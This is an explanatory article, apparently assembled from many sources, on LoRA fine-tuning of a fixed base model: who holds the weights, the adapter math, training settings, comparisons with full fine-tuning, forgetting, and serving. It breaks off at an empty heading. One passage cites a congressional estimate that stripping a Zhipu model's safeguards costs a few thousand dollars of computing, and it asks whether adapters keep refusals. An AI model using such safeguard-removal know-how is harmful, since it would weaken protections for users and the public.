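# Customer fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on a fixed base model

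## Customers, providers and a fixed base model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a large language model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original model, called the base model, unchanged. For example, a company that wants a model to answer support tickets in its house format can train an adapter on examples of good answers. Usually one organisation (the provider) trains or hosts the base model and another (the customer) supplies the data. The customer's adapter therefore depends on a base model that the customer may not own, may never see, and often cannot stop the provider from replacing.

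### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The layers do their calculations using stored numbers called weights, and a big model has many billions of them. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, an October 2026 introduction for software developers, makes the usual distinction between training, which adjusts the weights, and inference, the ordinary use of the model, which applies them to new input.

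Most of the weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Each row of the grid produces one number of the output by multiplying every input number by the weight in the same position and adding up the results. If a row holds 2, 0 and −1 and the input is 3, 5 and 4, the output number is 6 + 0 − 4, or 2. Real matrices have thousands of rows, but the operation is the same. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the input affects one part of the output, so changing enough of the weights changes what the layer passes on and, eventually, which words the model produces.

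A provider sets the weights in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The resulting pretrained-only model can continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones.

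Later training supplies those habits. The provider trains the model on examples of instructions followed well. It also does safety training, which uses examples or ratings that favour refusing harmful requests and behaving acceptably in general. GPT-4 went through this sequence. According to Microsoft, OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining and has a different aim, but it changes the same weights. No weights are reserved for refusals, and many of those that make a model decline to explain how to build a bomb also help it write grammatically or in French.

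The base model that a customer starts from has normally been through both stages. Research papers often use "base" for the pretrained-only model, which often causes confusion. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, on the customer's examples. For its hosted service, Microsoft asks for a file of sample conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the customer wants. A job needs at least ten examples, but ten will not noticeably change the model's responses, and Microsoft suggests starting with 50 well-made ones and working up to hundreds or thousands. Training on these pairs of prompts and answers is called supervised fine-tuning. Customers can also train some models on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning against an automatic grader.

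A customer could get much of this by writing longer instructions. But a fine-tuned model needs fewer instructions and examples in each request, which saves time and money, and a training set can hold far more examples than a prompt can. Even so, *AI on Azure 101* recommends first trying an existing model on representative cases and skipping training if it performs well enough.

### A small addition to a frozen model

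Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it leaves the customer with a second complete model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights fills about 60 gigabytes, so ten customised versions would fill 600. LoRA avoids this copying by freezing all the base model's weights and placing a pair of much smaller matrices beside some or all of its weight matrices. Input passes through both the original matrix and the small pair, and the model adds the two results. Training adjusts only the small matrices. Whoever runs the model can detach them to restore the base model's original behaviour, or replace them with another customer's set.

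Adapter files are typically tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, though this depends on the size of the base model and how much capacity the customer gives the adapter. It is less clear how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Microsoft tells its customers that LoRA does not significantly affect performance. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells LoRA training through a service named Tinker, says in its *LoRA Primer* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small to medium-sized supervised datasets, but falls behind once a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. Most customers' datasets are probably small enough for LoRA to match full fine-tuning.

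### Who holds the base and who holds the adapter

Two products can use the same training method but leave the customer in very different positions, because the files are stored in different places. Most current practice follows one of three arrangements.

| | Base weights | Adapter | Training data | Who decides when the base changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | On the provider's servers | On the provider's servers, for one customer's use | Customer uploads it | Provider |
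| Model on a device | Part of the operating system | App developer, who sends it to users' devices | Stays with the developer | Provider, through system updates |
| Open weights | Customer has a copy | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft Foundry is a hosted platform for building AI applications. Microsoft is unusually open about its fine-tuning method, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that the service uses LoRA. A customer picks a base model from a list, uploads training examples and submits a job, which takes minutes to hours. The service saves a working version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. The customer deploys one of them and sends requests to it by name, paying an hourly hosting fee even when no requests arrive. Microsoft deletes a deployment that goes unused for 15 days but keeps the fine-tuned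 model so that it can be redeployed.

In return, the customer gets exclusive use of the fine-tuned model. Microsoft promises that no other customer can access it, that neither the prompts nor the training data go to OpenAI or any other model maker, and that the customer may delete the model at any time. A customer can also copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription, but only within the same tenant (its own organisation's Azure account). None of these operations gives the customer a file of weights. Microsoft's guides to them don't explicitly ban downloads, so the claim that the customer receives no files is an inference from how the service works. That inference is fairly safe for OpenAI's closed models, because Microsoft offers fine-tuning of those only on its own computing capacity. Customers who supply their own virtual machines can choose among more models, but none of OpenAI's.

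Many of the people who pay for a LoRA adapter therefore see only a new model name in a menu. In October 2026 Microsoft made the parts easier to see with a preview feature that lets several adapters share one hosted copy of an open model. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* describes a company with one adapter for customer support and another for finance, both attached to a single model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Each adapter has its own name, and the customer can replace or delete one without affecting the other, but neither can run without the matching version of the base model.

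Hosted services are quickly changing which models customers can fine-tune, phasing out the better-known closed ones and adding open ones. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under Microsoft's retirement schedule as of June 2026, training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and their smaller variants on Foundry was to end for new customers in October 2026, while existing customers can continue until at least April 2027. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, but with gated access. In the spring of 2026, Foundry offered fine-tuning of four open models in preview: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The shared-adapter feature launched with support for four newer or larger open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of Programmed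 Training on 24 November, in which customers write the training procedure and Microsoft runs the hardware.

A hosted service can let customers take their trained weights elsewhere, as Tinker does. Thinking Machines runs the training on its own machines, but customers can download the weights either as an adapter to run on top of the base model or as one complete model, and can publish either, according to *Manage Checkpoints*. This is practical because Tinker's customers can train open models such as Qwen3.5, whose base weights anyone can download separately. An adapter for a closed model would be of little use to a customer without the base weights.

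On Apple's phones, tablets and computers, the base language model comes with the operating system and runs on the device, and any app can use it. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes how app developers can train adapters for this model. They download a toolkit that includes a copy of the model's files, then train on a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or on a Linux machine with graphics processors. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 samples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes. Apple advises developers to store adapters on a server rather than in the app. Each user's device then downloads the adapter that fits its system. Developers need Apple's permission to release an adapter, but not to train or test one.

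Under Apple's scheme, the customer holds the adapter as a file and can train it without uploading any examples to Apple. The customer does not control the base model, because an app has to work with whatever model the user's system contains. The scheme covers only version 26 of Apple's operating systems, and Apple dropped it for version 27.

With open weights, anyone can download the base model. A customer can then train it with LoRA or in full, run the result on its own or rented machines, and keep an old base for as long as it likes, all without the provider. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a November story for the security news site The Record, reported on a congressional investigation into American firms that do this with Chinese models. The firms named were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool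 Cursor. Investigators found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

Smalley says only that the three companies deploy open models, which they could do without fine-tuning them. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny, gives more detail about Airbnb. It says the investigators' report describes customised Qwen models running on US infrastructure, including a fine-tuned one that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases. Airbnb and DoorDash had reportedly paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no continuing contract with them. If so, the provider may not know who its customers are.

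The provider also cannot recall open weights once someone has downloaded them. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, leaving no sign of its origin. The committees are arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, but their point applies to open weights from any country.

### What the split leaves open

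A customer who has both the base model and the adapter can merge them into a single ordinary model. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* describes the procedure. Can someone who receives only the merged model recover the base and the adapter from it? Providers also release new base models often, and a customer with a good adapter for the old one will want to know whether it works on the new one, or whether at least some of the effort carries over.

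The remaining question is whether the base model and a customer's adapter together still refuse what the base model refused alone. The House committees put the cost of deliberately removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model, developed by Zhipu, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Most customers aren't trying to remove safeguards and train on support tickets or sales records. LoRA also leaves every weight shaped by the provider's safety training unchanged, but both the base and the adapter shape the answers users get.

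## How a low-rank adapter is trained

A new adapter has no effect on the model. Training changes the adapter's values over hundreds or thousands of small steps to bring the model's answers closer to the customer's examples. Most of the practical advice about LoRA follows from the arithmetic for a single weight matrix.

### The formula

Take one weight matrix of the base model, W₀, with d rows and k columns, and an input x of k numbers. With LoRA's two small matrices, A and B, beside it, the layer's output is:

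h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

A has r rows and k columns, so it reduces the k input numbers to r. B has d rows and r columns and expands those r numbers to d. The layer multiplies these d numbers by the constant scaling factor α/r and adds them to the output of W₀. The sum, h, still has d numbers, so the rest of the model needs no changes. The rank r is usually between 1 and a few hundred, while d and k are often in the thousands.

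The rank limits how many independent patterns in its input an adapter can respond to. Suppose the input is 3, 5 and 4, the layer has two outputs, and both the rank and the scaling factor are 1. If A's single row is 1, 0 and −1, then Ax is 3 − 4, or −1. If B's two entries are 2 and 0.5, the adapter adds −2 to the first output and −0.5 to the second. The adapter is equivalent to the matrix BA, whose rows are 2, 0, −2 and 0.5, 0, −0.5. Both are multiples of A's only row, as is always the case at rank 1. At rank 16, every row of BA is a weighted sum of A's 16 rows, so the adapter can respond to at most 16 independent patterns.

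Limiting the rank greatly reduces the number of values to train. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 values. An adapter trains only A and B, whose combined size is proportional to the rank. At rank 16, they hold 65,536 values each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full number.

Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). Earlier work had shown that pretrained models can learn a new task even when training can only move their weights within a small random subspace. Hu's team guessed that the weight change a task requires also has a low rank. On GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288, a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks. Thinking Machines attributes less of the method's success to low rank. It argues that reinforcement learning and small supervised datasets supply little information, which a reduced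 set of trained values can easily hold.

### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of examples, such as 16 support tickets with good replies. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for each token of the reply, given the ticket and the reply tokens before it. The model applies the formula above at each adapted matrix, so the probabilities depend on both the base model and the adapter.

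The training program then measures the error, or loss. For each reply token, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and it averages these values over the batch. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, in units called nats.

Next comes the backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each trained value. These responses are called gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output h. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for the weight matrix is G = gxᵀ, a grid of d by k numbers, where xᵀ is the input written as a row. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the two gradients that LoRA needs instead:

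gradient for B = (α/r)GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)BᵀG

The program computes no gradient for W₀, but it must pass the error back through W₀ to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Every step therefore uses the whole base model, even though none of it changes.

Finally, an optimiser moves each value in A and B a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser Adam or its close relative AdamW. Both keep two running averages for every trained value, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to even out the moves. The program then repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

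LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the first forward pass gives exactly the base model's output. Random values in both matrices would change that output before any training. If both matrices started at zero, neither could train, because the gradient for B contains A and the gradient for A contains B. With only B at zero, the first step changes B but not A, and both can change from the second step on.

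This also means that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ from the first step. If the optimiser subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient from each value, the first step changes the weights by −ηG in full fine-tuning and by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA in LoRA. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along the r random directions in A.

The scaling factor keeps the size of the update steady when the rank changes. BA is a sum of r products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Without this division, an adapter of rank 64 would begin by changing the model about four times as fast as one of rank 16. Researchers at Thinking Machines saw identical learning curves for different ranks early in training and worried that a bug had made their program ignore the rank.

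The constant α sets the overall strength of the adapter's update. Hu and colleagues point out that under Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so they set it once and did not tune it. A common value today is 32, which gives a scaling factor α/r of 2 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 64.

### Why memory falls

Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. Each of the last three often takes more bytes than the weight. LoRA stores gradients and running averages only for the adapter's weights.

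Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This checkpoint size is for rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of matrix in each layer, and adapting more of the model at a higher rank produces a bigger file. The base model and a hundred such adapters take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Training speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics processor. On standard language-understanding tests with smaller models, LoRA scored about the same as full fine-tuning or slightly higher.

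LoRA also takes less computation than full fine-tuning. For an N by N weight matrix, full fine-tuning does about 3N² multiplications per token: N² in the forward pass, N² to carry the error back and N² for the weight gradient. LoRA skips the weight gradient for this matrix and adds 6Nr multiplications for the adapter. For the 4,096-wide matrix at rank 16, the total is 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

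The 350 gigabytes left in GPT-3's case is the size of the base model at two bytes per weight, so any further saving has to come from the base. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that quantizes the frozen base, storing most weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The storage format has only 16 possible values, spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually follow, and each block of 64 weights has its own scale. Whenever a layer needs its weights, the program converts them back to 16 bits, both to compute the layer's output and to carry the error backwards. The adapter stays in 16 bits and is the only part that changes. Memory for fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights fell from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one graphics processor. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of quality against ordinary 16-bit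 training, although their comparisons with full fine-tuning used much smaller models. A QLoRA adapter is trained with the rounded weights, which somewhat complicates merging it later.

Choosing a tiny rank saves very little memory during training, even when the base is stored in 4 bits. Dettmers and colleagues measured one case with a 7-billion-weight model, in which the 4-bit base took 5,048 megabytes and the adapter took 26.

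### Layers, learning rate and batch size

Early comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning disagreed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) looked for the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate for each condition, so that a bad setting wouldn't disadvantage either method, and compared loss instead of scores on particular tests. The supervised experiments used two large public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning.

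One condition concerns which matrices get an adapter. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token on its own and holds most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later users did the same. Thinking Machines found that this works clearly worse than adapting the MLP. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 learned less than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, even though each had about 250 million trained values. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones made no difference. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that a 7-billion-weight model needed adapters on all its layers to match full fine-tuning. A possible reason is that the parts of a network with the most weights have the most influence on how it learns early in fine-tuning, and attention-only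 adapters don't change those parts.

Customers probably get the learning rate wrong more often than any other setting. In these experiments the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and a formula fitted to 14 models put the ratio at 9.8. According to Thinking Machines, people who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA without changing their learning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly. The best rate barely depends on the rank, varying by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. For runs under about a hundred steps it is higher, perhaps 15 times the full fine-tuning rate, because B starts at zero and changes to A have almost no effect on the output while B is small.

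Nobody has a good explanation for why the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The obvious derivation predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32, but in experiments the ratio doesn't depend on width in this way. It may also vary with the set-up. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the usual range as 10 to 100. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) varied the starting values and the scaling factor, and reports that the best rate carried over from LoRA to full fine-tuning. For a customer that writes its own training code, a ratio of ten is a starting point for a search.

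Batch size matters less. Larger batches use hardware more efficiently, but they raise LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank doesn't help. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches anyway, so a customer can mostly avoid the problem. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, suggests fewer than 32 examples per batch.

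### How much an adapter can learn

With adapters on every layer and a suitable learning rate, high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning on both large supervised datasets. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then kept learning but more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity.

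The explanation relies on rough estimates. Earlier research estimated that a neural network can store about two bits of information per weight after long training. A typical text dataset contains at most about one bit of new information per token, judging by how well models predict it. Thinking Machines advises its customers to have at least as many trained values in the adapter as tokens in the training answers. It calls this a very rough approximation. Memorising a dataset word for word probably takes more capacity than learning from it.

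By this rule, most customers are far below the limit. An adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 0.7 billion trained values at rank 256, and so about 88 million at rank 32, the default on the company's service. Reaching the limit at rank 32 would take roughly 290,000 support replies of 300 tokens each. The 5,000 samples that Apple suggests for a complex task would total 1.5 million tokens at the same length. Frankle and colleagues trained on up to 20 billion tokens of unstructured text, nearly 30 tokens for each trained value in even the rank-256 adapter, and the rule would predict a shortfall there.

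Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In its common "policy gradient" form, the model may write thousands of tokens in an attempt at a problem, but the grader gives only one score at the end. A right-or-wrong score supplies at most one bit. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trained values, almost ten times as many.

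The experiments agreed with the estimate. On school mathematics and harder competition problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, and it tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its surroundings as well as collect rewards, because the model could learn much more from each attempt. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so an outside check is useful. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics problems for 500 steps. Its rank-1 adapter matched the rewards of full fine-tuning and used much less memory.

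### Is there still a gap?

For supervised learning, the best evidence on real customer data suggests that LoRA does very slightly worse than full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared the two methods on four datasets from customers of Baseten, their employer. They trained nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, for one epoch on 5,000 examples from each dataset, and tried several learning rates for both methods. Full fine-tuning ended with a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average difference in loss shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. A difference of 0.003 nats means that the model gives the right token about 0.3% less probability.

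O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning and well above Thinking Machines' tenfold ratio. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Baseten team tried only a handful of widely spaced rates, many of which gave nearly the same loss. The team also lowered the learning rate during training, whereas Thinking Machines kept it constant. When the team tried a constant rate of 0.001, the results were consistently worse.

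Higher ranks helped up to about 64 and hardly at all beyond that. Rank 32 was less than 0.003 nats worse than rank 64, with half as many trained values, so it seems a sensible choice for a customer with a few thousand examples. After about two epochs, loss on held-out examples started to rise, the quality of the answers stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Customers of services such as Microsoft's can then go back to the checkpoint from an earlier epoch.

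Other reported gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning may be due to poor settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods at recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each at learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. A later search showed that both learning rates had been four times too high, which had lowered LoRA's score on the validation data by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The choice of learning rate could therefore account for the whole difference, although LoRA's greater sensitivity to a bad choice is still a disadvantage for anyone who can't run a search.

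A different response is to change how LoRA trains. In *LoFT*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser is part of the problem. Updating A and B in the same step adds a change to their product that has no equivalent in full fine-tuning. The size of the update also depends on how BA is split between the two matrices, which is arbitrary. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same but changes the next step. Adam's running averages are a further problem because they were built up at earlier values of A and B, so they no longer fit the directions in which the adapter can now move. LoFT updates one matrix at a time, rescales the gradients so that the split makes no difference, and converts the running averages to the current directions at every step. It doesn't need α. At the highest rank the matrix allows,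 LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW.

In tests of commonsense reasoning at rank 16, LoFT averaged 76.1% on the original LLaMA-7B, against 73.6% for LoRA. The gap was much larger on LLaMA2-7B, at 80.5% against 68.7%, but small on the newer LLaMA3-8B, at 85.6% against 85.0%. LoFT lost much less accuracy than LoRA at very low ranks. On four image-classification datasets, LoFT averaged 76.1%, LoRA 75.5% and full fine-tuning 75.9%. LoFT uses up to a quarter more training memory than LoRA, though a simplified version uses less than 6% more and is only slightly less accurate.

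Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, doubt that gains like these come from better methods. Of the 64 papers they reviewed on improved versions of LoRA, 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. They then tested nine improved versions, including LoFT, against plain LoRA, searching widely over learning rates for each. All the methods peaked within one or two per cent of each other. Part of their data for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model trained on mathematics, shows how a comparison at one rate can mislead. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts A and B from the strongest components of the base weights.

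| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

PiSSA clearly beats LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002 but loses to it at 0.00063, and their best scores are almost equal. The choice of learning rate may well also explain LoFT's 12-point lead on LLaMA2-7B, since plain LoRA scored worse there than on the older model. Lee and colleagues did not include LoFT in their tests on 7- and 13-billion-weight models, so they haven't ruled out an advantage at that size. For most customers, searching over learning rates is still a better use of time than trying a new version of LoRA.

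### Equal scores, different weights

All these comparisons measure how well the model does the customer's task. Two models can do it equally well after quite different changes to their weights, and the differences may show up elsewhere. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for them using singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. These directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the strength of each piece is its singular value. The strongest pieces have the most influence on what the matrix does.

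Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components (those with the largest singular values) were nearly all original components, slightly rotated or rescaled. After LoRA, some of the strongest were new, and the researchers call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix counts as an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A vector can be unlike each of the original directions even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector that mixes all of them equally has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

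Low rank makes intruder dimensions likely because it confines LoRA's whole change to a few directions, each of which can become strong enough to rank among the matrix's main directions. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

Intruders seem to matter for forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. The study measured forgetting by how well the model still predicted general text and by its scores on unrelated tests. It did not test refusals of harmful requests, which a later section covers. With ordinary settings, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both were equally accurate on the new task, in line with Frankle and colleagues' findings. At high learning rates, LoRA developed more intruders and could forget more than full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa,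 a small model for classifying text, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount forgotten was 0.97. Accuracy on the new task had no clear relation to the number of intruders.

This correlation could arise simply because heavier training causes both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened the top intruder in each matrix of a finished model and tested the model again. For LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and 0.1% of the accuracy. Weakening original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse, which suggests that the intruders themselves cause forgetting. At rank 16, the same cut removed 46.5% of the forgetting but 15% of the accuracy, so at that rank the model's accuracy also depended heavily on the intruders.

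Holding α at 8 gave the same accuracy on the new task as setting it to twice the rank, but produced more intruders and more forgetting. At rank 64, twice the rank would be an α of 128, whereas Baseten's team got the lowest loss with 32. They tested only 16, 32 and 64, at one learning rate, and did not measure forgetting. For now, the two recommendations serve different aims, and a customer who cares about the model's general abilities would need to test those abilities directly.

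*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that how often intruders appear depends heavily on the base model. Among adapters of rank 256, the share of adapted matrices with intruders was zero in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama models, and 91% in Mistral-7B. The paper derives a formula that uses only the singular values of the original weights to estimate how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in a given matrix. An intruder appears when the update's strongest single direction crosses that threshold, whatever the update's total size. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none comes close. The formula's estimate was within a factor of two of the true threshold for 82% of matrices. Using one typical value for all the matrices in an adapter would be as accurate, but finding that value requires measuring the adapter first. The formula is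 more useful for identifying vulnerable matrices in advance. Limiting the update in each matrix accordingly cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss in task performance.

It is less clear how rank affects forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly the same forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when successive tasks were unrelated enough, and only moderate variation on more realistic tests. Shuttleworth and colleagues got a different result when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each finished adapter into the weights before training the next. Each round added its own intruder dimensions. LoRA initially matched full fine-tuning but forgot earlier tasks faster, and the lowest ranks did worst.

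RoBERTa is small and old, and six unrelated tasks are a harsher test than monthly updates to a support assistant. Still, a customer with new data can easily avoid the build-up by training a fresh adapter on the original base model, using the old and new examples together, instead of adding one adapter on top of another.

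## Serving an adapter beside the base or merging it in

A finished adapter only works in combination with the base model. The server can keep the two separate and add their results while it answers each request, or the provider or customer can add the adapter to the base weights once, in advance, and run the result as an ordinary model. Both methods give the same answers in exact arithmetic, but they differ in speed and memory use. Merging can also erase part of what the adapter learned, because computers round the weights they store.

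### One request by two routes

If a retailer's adapter is kept separate from the base model, a shopper's question about a refund reaches the server with the adapter's name. The server checks whether that adapter is already in the memory of its graphics processor (GPU) and fetches it if not. For every token of the question and the reply, the server computes W₀x and (α/r)BAx at each adapted matrix and adds them, just as in training.

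If the adapter is merged, someone has already computed a new matrix to replace each adapted one:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so the merged matrix W′ can replace W₀ in the model. The server then computes W′x without a separate adapter, but the request must go to a machine that holds this retailer's copy of the model.

A 2 by 2 example shows that a layer gives the same output whether the adapter is served beside the base or merged in. Suppose W₀ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), A is the single row (1, −1), B is the column (0.5, 2), and the scaling factor is 2. For the input x = (3, 1), W₀x is (6, 6). Ax is 2, so BAx is (1, 4), which scales to (2, 8). Adding this to W₀x gives the layer's output, (8, 14). Merging instead adds 2BA, which has rows (1, −1) and (4, −4), to W₀. The merged matrix W′ has rows (3, −1) and (5, −1), so W′x is (9 − 1, 15 − 1), or (8, 14) again.

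Hu and colleagues presented this as an advantage over older adapters, which added layers that the model had to run after its existing ones. On GPT-2 medium, a small model, two such designs made a single 128-token input take 21% and 30% longer to process. A merged LoRA model takes exactly as long as the base. The documentation for Hugging Face's PEFT library gives a single command for merging.

### Many customers on one base

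To produce one token, a GPU has to read almost all of a model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore collect requests into batches and apply each weight they read to the whole batch. Requests from many customers can share a batch when the adapters are kept separate, because they all use the same W₀, but not when the adapters are merged, because each customer's weights are then different.

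Each request in a mixed batch may need its own A and B, and running the adapters one after another would waste much of the time that batching saves. Punica, a research system from 2023, solved this with a method called SGMV, which is explained in Pioneer's company blog post *The 33rd adapter problem*. The server groups the batch's tokens by adapter and multiplies the whole batch by the base weights once. A single GPU program then applies the right A and B to each group. According to Pioneer, the time this takes depends on batch size and adapter rank, and hardly at all on the number of different adapters.

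S-LoRA, another research system from the same year, handles collections of adapters too large to fit on a GPU. It keeps all of them in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need, so one machine can serve thousands. Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now include versions of these techniques. NVIDIA's server software similarly keeps recently used adapters on the GPU and the rest in main memory.

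Loading an adapter onto the GPU takes time, perhaps tens of milliseconds. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Toppings* that this also delays other customers, because a server that adds new requests to a running batch has to pause the replies already in progress while the adapter loads. Customers who rarely send requests probably cause most of these pauses, because their adapters are the least likely to be on the GPU already.

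Serving many adapters beside one base model takes much less memory than merging each into its own copy. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 60 megabytes. The base model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the base and 100 adapters need about 22 gigabytes and fit easily on one large GPU, whereas 100 merged copies would need 1,600 gigabytes.

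The main expense of serving merged copies is GPU memory, because a model has to be loaded there before it can answer promptly. Disk space is cheap, and a provider could store the 35 terabytes for a hundred copies of GPT-3 without much trouble. But if a customer sends only a few requests an hour, its merged copy would sit idle almost all the time. Merging makes more sense for a customer with enough traffic to keep its own machine busy, or for one that runs its own model and has only one adapter.

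### What the extra step costs

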